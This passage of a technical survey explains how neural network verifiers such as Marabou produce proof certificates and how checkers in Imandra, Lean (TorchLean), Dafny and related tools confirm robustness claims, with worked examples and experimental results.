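### The example as a proof tree

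The linear part of the example query, including all five equations, has the solution x1 = x2 = 0, f1 = 0, f2 = 1, a2 = 1 and y = 2. This solution breaks the ReLU constraint because z2 is 0 while f2 is 1. Since the linear part has a solution, no contradiction vector exists yet, by the Farkas lemma, and the verifier has to split.

The certificate records the splits as a tree. Each inner node names a ReLU and has one branch for each case. A split changes only the limits: in the active case a2 = 0 and z2 ≥ 0, and in the inactive case f2 = 0 and z2 ≤ 0. Each leaf contains a contradiction vector for the limits on its branch. One split and two leaves are enough for the example:

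| | Second ReLU active | Second ReLU inactive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplier for equation 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Multiplier for equation 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Multiplier for equation 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplier for equation 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplier for equation 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | −4·x1 + x2 − y − a1 + 2·a2 | −2·x1 − x2 + 2·f2 − y − a1 |
| Largest value within the limits | −0.5 | −1.5 |

In the active case, x2 contributes at most 1 and −y at most −1.5, while the other three terms contribute at most 0. The sum contains x2 − 4·x1, which is the network's output in this case according to the hand proof. In the inactive case, f2 is 0, so no term can offset −y.

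Many vectors can prove the same contradiction. In the inactive case, equation 3 is enough by itself, because 2·f2 − f1 − y is at most −1.5 when f2 = 0 and f1 ≥ 0. A vector with small errors often still works. If the multiplier for equation 2 in the active case were 1.99 instead of 2, the sum would be −3.99·x1 + 0.99·x2 + 0.01·z2 − y − a1 + 2·a2. Since z2 is at most 1, the largest value is still −0.5. A verifier can therefore search for vectors in fast floating-point arithmetic and leave the exact calculation to the checker.

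### How Marabou finds the vectors

The simplex method adds multiples of equations to one another, so every equation it derives is a combination of the original ones. Marabou records the multipliers. When the method derives an equation that the limits can't satisfy, its multipliers form the contradiction vector. In the active case, one such equation is y = x2 − 4·x1 − a1 + 2·a2. Under the limits, the right side is at most 1, but y is at least 1.5.

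Bound tightening may narrow the variables' limits many thousands of times in a run, and each new limit may depend on earlier ones. Storing a proof of every step would take a lot of memory, and many of the steps contribute nothing to the final contradiction. Marabou instead stores two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its current upper limit. Each vector records how to derive the limit directly from the limits in the query and those set by the splits on the branch. With n variables and m equations, the vectors contain 2·n·m numbers in total, however many steps the run takes.

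When Marabou tightens a limit, it calculates the new vector from the stored ones. Here is one way to do this in the active case:

1. Equation 2 says that z2 = x2 − x1, so z2 ≤ 1. The vector is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0).
2. Equation 5 says that f2 = z2 + a2, so f2 ≤ 1. The new vector is the one from step 1 plus −1 for equation 5, which gives (0, 1, 0, 0, −1).
3. Equations 1 and 4 say that f1 = 2·x1 + x2 + a1, so f1 ≥ 0. The vector is (1, 0, 0, −1, 0).
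4. Equation 3 says that y = 2·f2 − f1, so y ≤ 2. The new vector is twice the one from step 2, minus the one from step 3, plus 1 for equation 3. This gives (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2).

The last vector, the one in the table, gives a tighter limit than step 4 because the terms with x1 and x2 combine before the limits are substituted. The steps give only y ≤ 2, which doesn't contradict y ≥ 1.5, but the vector gives y ≤ 1, which does. Isac and colleagues prove that the stored vectors always justify the current limits, and note that a vector may give a tighter limit than the verifier's current one.

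### Limits that depend on a ReLU

Some limits follow from a ReLU constraint, which is not one of the equations. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 5, then so is its output. The equation f = z + a doesn't prove this, because a can be positive. The certificate records such a step as a lemma, which consists of the rule used, the new limit and a vector that proves the old one. The checker must know the permitted rules in advance. Desmartin and colleagues list the eight that Marabou uses for f = ReLU(z) and a = f − z:

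| Known limit | New limit |
| --- | --- |
| f ≤ c | z ≤ c |
| z ≥ 0 | a ≤ 0 |
| f ≥ c, with c > 0 | a ≤ 0 |
| a ≥ c, with c > 0 | f ≤ 0 |
| f ≥ c, with c < 0 | f ≥ 0 |
| z ≤ c, with c ≥ 0 | f ≤ c |
| a ≤ c | z ≥ −c |
| z ≥ c, with c ≤ 0 | a ≤ −c |

These rules can replace a split. In the example, the negated claim forces f2 to be at least 0.75, as before, so the third rule gives a2 ≤ 0. The vector for the active case then refutes the whole query, so the certificate needs one lemma and one leaf instead of a split and two leaves.

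### Results on the aircraft networks

Isac and colleagues tested proof production on ACAS Xu, with four properties for each of the 45 networks. Marabou returned unsat for 113 of the 180 queries. Producing proofs increased its running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof usually took considerably less time than answering the query.

The 113 proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them, or about one in 19,000. A proof holds only if the checker accepts every leaf, which it did for 97 of the 113 queries. Isac and colleagues suspected that rounding errors in Marabou had caused the rejections. They sent the 77 rejected leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which found each one unsatisfiable in less than 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers had been right despite errors in some of its vectors.

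This suggests a division of labour in which general SMT solvers handle only single leaves. They perform poorly on whole networks, but they can handle a leaf and usually calculate exactly. In the experiment, the user had to trust cvc5 for the 77 leaves, but a solver that produces proofs could supply these missing parts of the certificate.

The low overhead applies to a restricted version of Marabou. Isac and colleagues had to turn off the bound propagation methods they hadn't yet added proofs for. They left Marabou's preprocessing on, but it ran before proof production started, so the certificates don't cover it.

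### A checker proved correct in Imandra

Users of the C++ checker have to trust its code and its floating-point arithmetic. If the largest value at a leaf is very close to 0, a rounding error could make the checker accept a vector that proves nothing. Imandra avoids both problems. It calculates exactly, and its users write programs and prove theorems about them in the same subset of OCaml, so the program they run is the one the theorem is about.

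Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) presented a first version in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. It was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu proofs, but checked each one in less than 40 minutes. They had then proved some facts of linear algebra about it, but not that it was correct.

The published version of 2025 has a complete correctness proof. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, prove this theorem, where C is the list of ReLU constraints and T is the proof tree:

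if check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) = true, then no x satisfies A·x = 0, l ≤ x ≤ u and every constraint in C

The function check_tree works through the tree from the root:

1. At a leaf, it combines the equations as the vector prescribes and accepts the leaf if the largest value is negative.
2. At a split on a ReLU, it confirms that this ReLU is in C. Otherwise the certificate could split on an invented ReLU, whose two cases might not cover all possibilities.
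3. It sets the new limits for both branches and checks each branch in the same way.

A node may also split on a single variable, with one branch for values up to some number k and one for values from k upwards.

The correctness proof has four parts. One is a version of the Farkas lemma, which deals with the leaves. It turns each limit into an expression that can't be negative, such as 1 − x2, and adds these expressions to the combined equations, with multipliers that are not negative, until all variables cancel. For the active case in the example, this gives:

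(−4·x1 + x2 − y − a1 + 2·a2) + 4·x1 + (1 − x2) + (y − 1.5) + a1 + 2·(0 − a2) = −0.5

At a solution, the first bracket would be 0 and none of the other terms would be negative, so the total couldn't be −0.5. Imandra needs only this half of the lemma. The other half, that every unsatisfiable linear problem has a contradiction vector, ensures that a verifier can find one. If that half were false, the checker would reject more certificates, but it still wouldn't accept a wrong one.

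Another part of the proof shows that these expressions correspond to the equations and limits in the query. Imandra handled the equations with little help, but the limits took more work because the program reads some list entries by position and processes others one after another.

Desmartin and colleagues also prove that splits are covering, meaning that every solution of the original query satisfies the bounds of at least one branch. As printed, the lemma for ReLU splits mistakenly sets the upper bound of z to 0 in the active case, which would exclude every positive input. The program and the written proof correctly set the lower bound to 0, so the checker is not affected.

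The last part is an induction over the tree. If neither of a node's two branches has a solution and together they cover every case, the node has no solution. The same argument applies at each level up to the root.

### The cost of exact checking

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries, one about a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles and one about a robot's navigation:

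| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Unsat proofs from Marabou | 293 | 213 |
| Proofs smaller than 5 MB, which they checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof in the experiment, which left out the 50 largest proofs. On average, the Imandra checker took 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou and the C++ checker together. Running Marabou and then the Imandra checker takes between five and six times as long as running Marabou alone.

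Checking a proof should normally be easier than finding one, and the C++ times show that it can be. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to their choice of data structures. The checker stores vectors as lists, which simplify the correctness proof, but to read the hundredth entry, a program has to pass through the 99 before it. Most entries in a network's equations are 0, and in 2023 they had tried a structure that stores such vectors more efficiently and runs faster, but it was harder to verify.

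They suggest that the checker's time may grow in proportion to Marabou's, regardless of network size, but say this needs further study. Two averages from small networks are weak evidence for it.

### What remains trusted

The theorem covers trees with splits and contradiction vectors, but not the eight ReLU rules. Imandra had already proved each rule correct automatically in 2024, and the published checker includes code for the rules, but Desmartin and colleagues leave for future work the proof that lemmas in a tree are sound. In the example, the theorem therefore covers the certificate with two leaves but not the shorter one with a lemma. For the experiments, they turned the rules off in Marabou. Without the rules, the verifier has to split more often, and they call the rules key to scaling up to larger networks.

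The theorem also assumes that the limits in the query are correct. Marabou computes limits for the inner neurons by bound propagation before the search begins, and these become part of l and u. Suppose a bug limited f2 to 0.4 instead of 1, and the claim were y < 0.9. Equation 3 would then refute the negated claim, since 2·f2 − f1 − y is at most 0.8 − 0 − 0.9 = −0.1. The checker would accept this refutation, although the network outputs 1 at (0, 1). The two vectors for the example avoid this problem because they use only the box, the negated claim, the split and the fact that a1 is never negative.

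The largest gap is the step that turns the network file and the property into the query. The checker starts from A, u, l and C and doesn't read the network file. If the program that writes the query changed x2 − x1 to x2 + x1 in equation 2, Marabou could produce a valid certificate for a different network. Rounding a weight also changes the equations slightly.

To close this gap for the example, a prover would need a definition of the network N and a proof of the following statement:

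for all x1 and x2 in [0,1]: if N(x1, x2) ≥ 1.5, then the values of x1, x2, z1, z2, f1, f2, a1, a2 and y satisfy A·x = 0, l ≤ x ≤ u and C

Together with the checker's theorem, this implies that N(x1, x2) < 1.5 on the whole square. Five equations have short proofs because each repeats part of the definition of N. Desmartin and colleagues plan to connect the checker to specification languages such as Vehicle through a compiler that is proved correct.

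Users also have to trust Imandra and its exact arithmetic library, as well as the OCaml compiler if they run the checker outside Imandra. A theorem in Imandra is not automatically a theorem in Rocq or Isabelle. Desmartin and colleagues believe others could repeat the work in Isabelle, ACL2, Lean, PVS or Rocq. A Rocq version could use its checker inside a proof, as SMTCoq does, so users would need to trust only Rocq for this step.

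### Smaller proofs

The ACAS Xu proofs had about 13,000 leaves per query on average. Some certificates of this kind may have to be very large. Isac and colleagues point out that a method that gave a short proof for every unsat query may be impossible, and would settle the open problem in complexity theory of whether NP equals coNP.

But many individual certificates are larger than necessary. Desmartin and colleagues use the same example network to ask whether y can lie between 4 and 5, and their certificate for this query has a split and two leaves. The split is unnecessary because the query already limits f2 to at most 1. This makes 2·f2 − f1 − y at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2, so a single leaf with the vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) is enough.

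A program could look for such reductions after the search. It could replace a node's whole subtree with a leaf wherever one vector refutes the query at that node, and delete every lemma whose bound no later step uses. Nobody would have to verify this program, because the checker would examine the smaller certificate like any other and reject it if the program had deleted too much.

Contradiction vectors can also help during the search. The contradiction comes from the limits on the variables that remain in the combined equation, which in the active case above are x1, x2, y, a1 and a2. Any other branch with the same limits fails for the same reason, so the verifier can skip it. SAT and SMT solvers have long learned from conflicts in this way, and Isac and colleagues proposed that neural network verifiers use the vectors to do the same, which would shorten both the search and the certificate.

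### Other verifiers and activation functions

A verifier based on bound propagation needs a different kind of certificate. Many such verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, replace an undecided ReLU with linear inequalities. In the example, z2 lies between −1 and 1, and DeepPoly's upper limit for this range is f2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2. Since f1 is at least z1, this gives:

y = 2·f2 − f1 ≤ z2 + 1 − z1 = 1 − 3·x1 ≤ 1

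This proves the claim y < 1.5 without a split. Marabou's eight rules can't express the argument, because they only change the limits of single variables, while DeepPoly's inequality relates f2 to z2. A checker would need a new rule that the straight line lies above the ReLU between the given limits. The certificate would also have to justify those limits, since the inequality is false for an input outside them. The rest is a combination of linear inequalities, so the existing method for checking leaves could handle it.

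Desmartin and colleagues expect activation functions made of linear pieces, such as the sign function and the maximum of several neurons, to be relatively easy to add. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid are harder. Marabou replaces them with looser linear bounds and doesn't generate proofs for this step. Its certificates therefore wouldn't be enough to verify a robustness claim about the tanh networks and vision transformers on which its 2023 version gave false answers.

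### Proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code

Proof-carrying code is a tradition in programming language research that keeps programs and the proofs about them in one language, so that the two can't drift apart. George Necula coined the term in the 1990s. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, extends the idea to programs that contain a neural network. She writes such a program as s(u ∘ f ∘ e). The function e turns physical quantities into network inputs, f is the network, u turns its outputs back into physical quantities, and s is the rest of the program. (This u has nothing to do with the upper limits above.) A proof about the whole program consists of three lemmas:

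1. The network f has the network property.
2. For every function g with the network property, u ∘ g ∘ e has the solution property.
3. For every function h with the solution property, s(h) has the program property.

Vehicle's car example fits this pattern. The first lemma is the network property, a linear bound that Marabou checks for the rescaled inputs. The second turns that bound into a statement about metres, and the third uses induction to show that the car stays on the road. Only the first lemma refers to a particular network, so only that lemma needs a new proof after retraining.

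A certificate can remove the need to trust the verifier in the first lemma. For the car, the lemma needs a certificate for each of Vehicle's two queries. The theorem about the checker then shows that neither query has a solution, and another proof must connect the queries to f. The car's network is also much larger than any in the Imandra experiments, with over 20,000 neurons compared with at most 137 ReLUs.

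Komendantskaya gives the example of a self-driving car following another car. With a braking constant B and a relative speed v, the network has to brake correctly whenever the distance exceeds v²/(2·B). This condition contains a square, so contradiction vectors can't handle it without a linear approximation. An exact proof would need evidence for polynomial inequalities, such as the sums of squares that HOL Light checks. She expects a similar obstacle for newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees, because their certificates will require a prover with a good probability theory library, such as Rocq with Mathematical Components.

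She also wants to verify the programs that turn a specification into a loss function for training. This is difficult because most logics used for this lack the "for all" quantifier that a robustness property needs. A mistake in such a program could produce a network that violates its specification, but the first lemma would fail when someone verifies the trained network.

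## Networks defined and bounded inside the prover, 2019 to 2026

A certificate shows that a list of equations and limits has no solution. To turn that into a theorem about a network, the prover needs a definition of the network as a function, which Vehicle's exported files deliberately leave out. Since 2019, several groups have written such definitions in Rocq, Imandra, Isabelle and Lean. With the definition, a prover can also itself calculate bounds for the network, so it needs no solver for easy queries.

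### Early definitions

Defining a network is easier than proving something about it for infinitely many inputs. The small example network takes one line each for z1, z2 and y in any of these provers.

MLCert, which Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart presented in 2019, imports networks from Python into Rocq. According to Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *CheckINN*, it treats floating-point numbers as strings of bits and proves generalisation bounds, not robustness. A generalisation bound limits how far a network's error rate on new data can exceed its error rate on the training data. Storing weights as bits makes the number of possible networks finite, and a standard argument then gives such a bound. For n weights of k bits and m training examples, the gap is, with 95% probability, at most:

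√((n·k·ln 2 + 3)/(2m))

With 1,000 weights of 2 bits each and 60,000 examples, the bound is about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. For StarChild's network, with 7,114 parameters of 32 bits each, the formula gives more than 1, so the bound is uninformative. Even a good bound applies to the average over all data, so it can't show that the label is stable in a particular box.

CheckINN, a library for Imandra, proves robustness. It also uses induction over the layers to prove claims about every network with a certain structure. A typical claim is that a network with no negative weights is monotonic, meaning that raising an input never lowers an output.

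How the CheckINN library stores a matrix largely determines what Imandra can prove. Lists suit proofs by induction, but reading one entry means unfolding several layers of recursion, which makes robustness proofs slow. With lists, CheckINN proved robustness only for small networks with integer weights. It used Blast, Imandra's SAT-based procedure, which can't handle real numbers and doesn't scale to large networks. Rounding real weights to integers also produces a different network.

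When CheckINN stored matrices as functions and records, Imandra's own automation could prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks, with integer or real weights, though specialised verifiers were faster. Desmartin and Komendantskaya's group knew of no earlier automatic proofs of such properties for common benchmarks in an interactive prover.

In *Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2023) formalised feed-forward networks in Isabelle in two ways and proved them equivalent. They also wrote an import tool for TensorFlow.js, a machine learning library, and tried it on a network that classifies digits on a dot-matrix display. The equivalence proof offers some protection against a faulty definition, because a mistake would have to occur in both versions to go unnoticed.

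Definitions need this protection because the kernel can't check whether they describe the intended network. As printed, CheckINN's definition of max pooling moves the window one place at a time, while PyTorch by default moves it by the window's width. A proof about one layer doesn't apply to the other. auto_LiRPA's bug also concerned how far the window moves.

Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, took a more direct route to an automatic proof. They verified a program in Rocq that turns a whole network into a single function made of linear pieces. For the example network, there are four:

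| Signs | Output y |
| --- | --- |
| z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 0 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | −2·x1 − x2 |
| z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x2 − 2·x1 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | x2 − 4·x1 |

To prove y < 1.5 on the square [0,1]², the user needs one proof per row. Rocq's tactic lra, a decision procedure for linear real arithmetic, can find each proof, and the kernel checks it, so the theorem depends on Rocq alone. But a layer of n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ pieces, and joining two layers can multiply their numbers of pieces, so the method suits only very small networks. Aleksandrov and Völlinger suggest Rocq as a fallback for questions that automatic tools fail to settle.

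### Bounds that the prover can calculate

Daggitt and colleagues argue against defining the network in the prover, partly because the network has no meaningful parts for a person to reason about. Bound propagation doesn't require such parts, because the same short argument works for every layer.

Take a layer that computes W·x + b. Split the weights into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries and replaces the others with 0, and W⁻, which does the same for the absolute values of the negative entries. Then W = W⁺ − W⁻. The soundness statement for intervals is:

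if l ≤ x ≤ u, then W⁺·l − W⁻·u + b ≤ W·x + b ≤ W⁺·u − W⁻·l + b

A term with a positive weight is largest at the upper limit of its input, and a term with a negative weight is largest at the lower limit. For z2 = x2 − x1 on the square, the limits are 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives valid limits for its output.

Someone has to prove this only once, for all weights and limits. For a particular network, the prover then only multiplies and adds, without building a tree of cases, and does about twice as much arithmetic as running the network. However, the bounds are loose. On the example, intervals gave y ≤ 2, which is too weak for the threshold of 1.5.

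Linear relaxation keeps more information by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs. If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then for every α between 0 and 1:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

Both inequalities follow by cases on the sign of z. When z is negative, ReLU(z) is 0, the left side is at most 0, and the right side is at least 0. When z is positive, ReLU(z) is z, the left side is at most z, and the right side exceeds z by −l·(u − z)/(u − l), which is nonnegative.

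The upper line is the DeepPoly line used earlier to prove y ≤ 1. The lower line depends on the choice of α. With α = 0 for the second ReLU, the example's output is at least −2·x1 − x2, which gives the exact lower limit of −3 on the square. With α = 1, the limit is only −4. A bad choice makes the result weaker but never false, so an untrusted program can choose α, and the prover only has to check that α lies between 0 and 1.

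### TorchLean: one graph for running and proving

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, built these methods into a Lean library that resembles PyTorch. Their aim was to prevent the network in a proof from drifting away from the one that runs. The library works as follows:

1. The user writes a network in Lean, or imports one that another tool has trained.
2. TorchLean turns it into a graph. Each node names an operation, such as "linear" or "relu", its inputs and the shape of its output.
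3. Lean can evaluate this graph with different kinds of numbers: real numbers for theorems, a model of single precision for exact runs, and intervals for bounds.
4. An outside program, which may use a graphics card, searches for good bounds and writes them to a file.
5. A checker written in Lean recalculates the bounds at each node from those at its inputs, and rejects the file if a claim is too strong.
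6. The checker then compares the scores. The network is robust if the lower limit for its label is above the upper limit for every other label.

The central theorem about intervals applies to whole graphs. Suppose every node's value follows from its inputs by the operation's definition, every node's interval follows from its inputs' intervals by the interval rule, and the network's inputs lie in their intervals. Then every node's value lies in its interval. The proof goes through the nodes in order, applying a one-layer statement at each.

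In TorchLean, shapes are part of the types, which catches a common programming mistake. A network should add a bias to each column of a table of scores, but a program may silently add it to each row instead if the sizes fit. TorchLean requires the user to state how to expand the bias.

George and colleagues proved that the translation into graphs preserves meaning for simple forward-running programs, but not yet for everything a user can write. TorchLean also includes optimisers and training loops, with optional GPU kernels. This weakens one argument for keeping networks outside the prover, namely that no prover supports training, although TorchLean is not meant to match PyTorch's speed.

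They tested the bounds on 30 queries about fully connected MNIST networks from VNN-COMP:

| Method | Queries certified, of 30 | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals, in Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Linear relaxation, in Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Linear relaxation in Lean, with imported values of α | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN, an outside program, on a processor | 13 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN on a graphics card | 13 | 7.67 s |

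α-CROWN is a relaxation method that searches for good values of α. Lean didn't check its 13 results, so at least seven of them remain without a checked counterpart. Importing its values of α made the Lean run faster but certified no further queries. George and colleagues conclude that the files would need more, such as better limits for the inner neurons or splits. The limits matter because they fix the upper line. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, the line has height 0.5 at z = 0. If interval propagation gives only −3 and 3, the height is 1.5.

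TorchLean's format for files from α,β-CROWN lets the producer mark a ReLU as active or inactive, but the checker accepts the mark only if the neuron's interval already implies it, so a mark can't replace a case split. In the example, the interval for z2 runs from −1 to 1, so the checker would reject either mark. A certificate can instead divide the input box and prove each part separately, but this takes many parts when there are many inputs.

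A second test used a classifier for handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 inputs, and Lean certified 318 of the 360 as robust with ε = 0.02. The check took 0.032 milliseconds per input on average. Because this classifier is linear and has no ReLUs, the result shows that the connection works but not that it can handle a difficult network.

Some of the uncertified inputs may be robust too, because the comparison treats the scores as independent. If label A's score is x + 1 and label B's is x, with x between −1 and 1, A's score is always higher by 1. But A's lower limit is 0 and B's upper limit is 1, so the check fails. Bounding the difference between the scores avoids this problem.

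### What "checked" means

George and colleagues distinguish proved results, for which Lean has a theorem, from checked results, for which a program written in Lean has examined some data. The six MNIST results are checked rather than proved, and the program used Lean's ordinary double-precision floating-point numbers.

Lean's kernel can't calculate with these numbers because compiled code outside the logic performs the operations. The kernel has no definition it could use to confirm that 1.0 + 1.0 is 2.0. Even when the program succeeds, the kernel has no proof that a particular query is unsat. A user has to add the result as an assumption before using it in a later proof, as with any oracle.

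Rounding creates a further gap, because the theorem about intervals is true for real numbers, but ordinary floating-point addition can push a bound past the true value. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which is more than the exact sum of the two stored numbers. A checker that uses this result as a lower bound excludes the exact sum.

Errors of this size rarely matter when the scores are far apart, though Jia and Rinard showed how to exploit small rounding errors. The Lean checker is also much simpler than a full verifier, and its rules for the supported operations are proved correct over the real numbers. Trusting a small oracle instead of a large one is an improvement, but the user still doesn't have a theorem that the kernel has accepted.

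| Part of the MNIST result | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Meaning of the graph | Defined in Lean |
| Interval rules for the supported operations | Proved for exact arithmetic |
| Linear relaxation | Proved for some operations, with looser bounds for others |
| Python script that converts the network and the query | Trusted |
| Lean's compiler and double-precision arithmetic | Trusted |

### A model of single precision

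TorchLean also contains number systems that the kernel can reason about. IEEE32Exec is a definition of single-precision arithmetic in Lean, bit by bit, including infinities, signed zeros and the special value "not a number". A separate model, FP32, describes each operation as an exact calculation followed by rounding. George and colleagues proved that the two agree for the basic operations as long as no result overflows:

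value(x ⊕ y) = round(value(x) + value(y))

The sign ⊕ stands for addition in IEEE32Exec. Similar statements hold for subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots.

FP32 makes it possible to bound rounding errors through a whole network. Given bounds on the errors in a node's inputs, a lemma about the node's operation bounds the error in its output, and induction over the graph extends this to the last layer. This gives a proved value for E, the rounding error that a safety margin has to exceed.

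The library can compute interval bounds in IEEE32Exec and round them outward, and George and colleagues proved that these bounds enclose the exact results. The MNIST checker could use such bounds, but IEEE32Exec is slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage of the search took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. That stage refined the controller instead of replaying bounds, so the figure is only an indication of how slow exact replay might be.

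A theorem about IEEE32Exec applies to a real processor only if the processor behaves like the model. TorchLean lets the user state this as an assumption of the theorem, much as an Isabelle locale states what the network must satisfy. The assumption has to specify the order of additions, among other things. If a graphics card adds in a different order, the theorem is still correct but doesn't apply to that card.

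### A certifier verified in Dafny

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) verified a complete program that certifies individual outputs as robust. They wrote it in Dafny, a language whose compiler also proves that a program meets its specification. They note that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, so they chose a simple method over a verifier with case splits.

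The method relies on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a function can change. For a pair of labels, the program calculates a number L such that moving the input by a Euclidean distance d changes the difference between their scores by at most L·d. If the chosen label's score exceeds every other label's by more than ε·L, using the L for that pair, every input within distance ε of the original gets the same label.

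The program calculates L in advance from the weights:

1. For each layer except the last, find an upper bound on the matrix's operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.
2. Multiply these bounds. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it adds no factor.
3. Multiply by the length of the difference between the two labels' rows in the last matrix.

In the example, the first matrix has norm 2.303 and the output weight vector (−1, 2) has norm √5, so L is about 5.15. At the centre of the square, y is −1.5, which is 3 below the threshold. The method therefore certifies every input within 3/5.15 ≈ 0.58 of the centre. The exact distance from the centre to the nearest input with label B is about 0.73.

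This isn't enough for the theorem about the square, whose corners are 0.71 from the centre. If a box allows each of n inputs to change by up to ε, its corners are ε·√n from the centre. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and √784 is 28, so covering a box with ε = 0.1 requires a certified distance of 2.8. The method works best on networks trained to have small Lipschitz bounds.

Its advantage is speed after the first stage. Certifying an output then takes one comparison per rival label and doesn't require the input, whereas Marabou would have to run new queries for every image.

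Verification also exposed errors in an existing certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues, who had developed the method. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to exploit it:

- For small weights, the program could calculate a Lipschitz bound that was far too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which hardly changes its true Lipschitz bounds. At ε = 1.58, the certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
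- The program certified any output in which all scores were equal, for every ε. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input with such an output.
- For very tiny weights, rounding turned the Lipschitz bound into 0.

The design was also flawed because it estimated norms by power iteration, which approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too small. The Dafny program instead uses an algorithm that always gives an upper bound, and it calculates with exact fractions.

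Tobler and colleagues proved the program correct for networks of matrices and ReLUs without bias terms. The theorem assumes that the scores are the network's exact outputs. If the program that computes them rounds, the top score's margin over another score may be slightly wrong, so some floating-point problems remain.

Dafny still relies on an SMT solver. It translates the claims about a program into formulas, normally sends them to Z3, and accepts the results without a proof. But here Z3 checks one short program before anyone uses it, without using the weights of any particular network. A wrong result would matter only if it concealed a real mistake in the program.

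### Proving the rules of a certifier

Singh and colleagues apply SMT solvers one step earlier, to the mathematical rules that programs such as α,β-CROWN rely on. Developers usually prove new rules on paper, which takes expertise and time. ProveSound, Singh and colleagues' procedure, automates the proofs.

A rule is sound if its output limits are valid whenever its input limits are. To check DeepPoly's ReLU rule, the solver looks for numbers l, u and z such that l ≤ z ≤ u but ReLU(z) lies outside the limits the rule calculates. An unsat answer proves the rule sound for every ReLU in every network.

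Rules for weighted sums are harder to check. DeepPoly starts with an expression in the previous layer's neurons, then repeatedly replaces each neuron with its own linear bound until only the network's inputs remain. The number of steps depends on the network, so no single formula can include them all. ProveSound users therefore supply an invariant, a statement that must remain true after each step. For an upper bound, the invariant is that the current expression is at least as large as the neuron's value. The solver checks that the invariant holds at the start and that one replacement preserves it.

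The formula for such a step describes only the neurons that the rule uses. A formula covering every possible connection in a network with 10,000 neurons would need about 100 million variables, too many for a solver to handle. With the smaller formula, Singh and colleagues could verify rules for networks with any number of layers, each with millions of parameters.

The result covers rules written in ConstraintFlow, a language designed for this purpose. It doesn't cover the libraries engineers use, whose code Singh and colleagues consider too complex to verify directly. A correct rule for average pooling would not have prevented auto_LiRPA from applying that rule to the wrong layer.

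### Trust against strength and speed

These methods move the solver or remove it, and each leaves something different to trust:

| Method | Work for each network or input | Still trusted, besides the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pieces in Rocq | One linear problem per piece | Rocq's kernel |
| TorchLean, as run on MNIST | Bounds for every node, in double precision | Lean's compiler, runtime arithmetic and the Python script |
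| Dafny certifier | Norms once per network, then a few comparisons per output | Dafny, its SMT solver and compiler, and the accuracy of the scores |
| ProveSound | None, since it checks only the rules | The SMT solver, ProveSound and the certifier's code |

All the methods except ProveSound define the network in the prover, so users can test a verifier's claims on it, a safeguard that Vehicle's users lack. The definition also lets the prover derive a solver's equations, so users don't have to trust a translator to produce them.

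Verification inside the prover is much weaker so far. Lean certified fewer than half as many MNIST queries as the unchecked program, and neither used case splits on neurons. Simple bounds may be enough for a controller with a few inputs or an image far from any boundary between labels, but they cannot settle a query that Marabou settles only after thousands of splits.

For such queries, a prover could combine its own definition of the network with Marabou's certificates and a checker like the one in Imandra. TorchLean already has the graph, but George and colleagues leave checking more kinds of solver certificates to future work.
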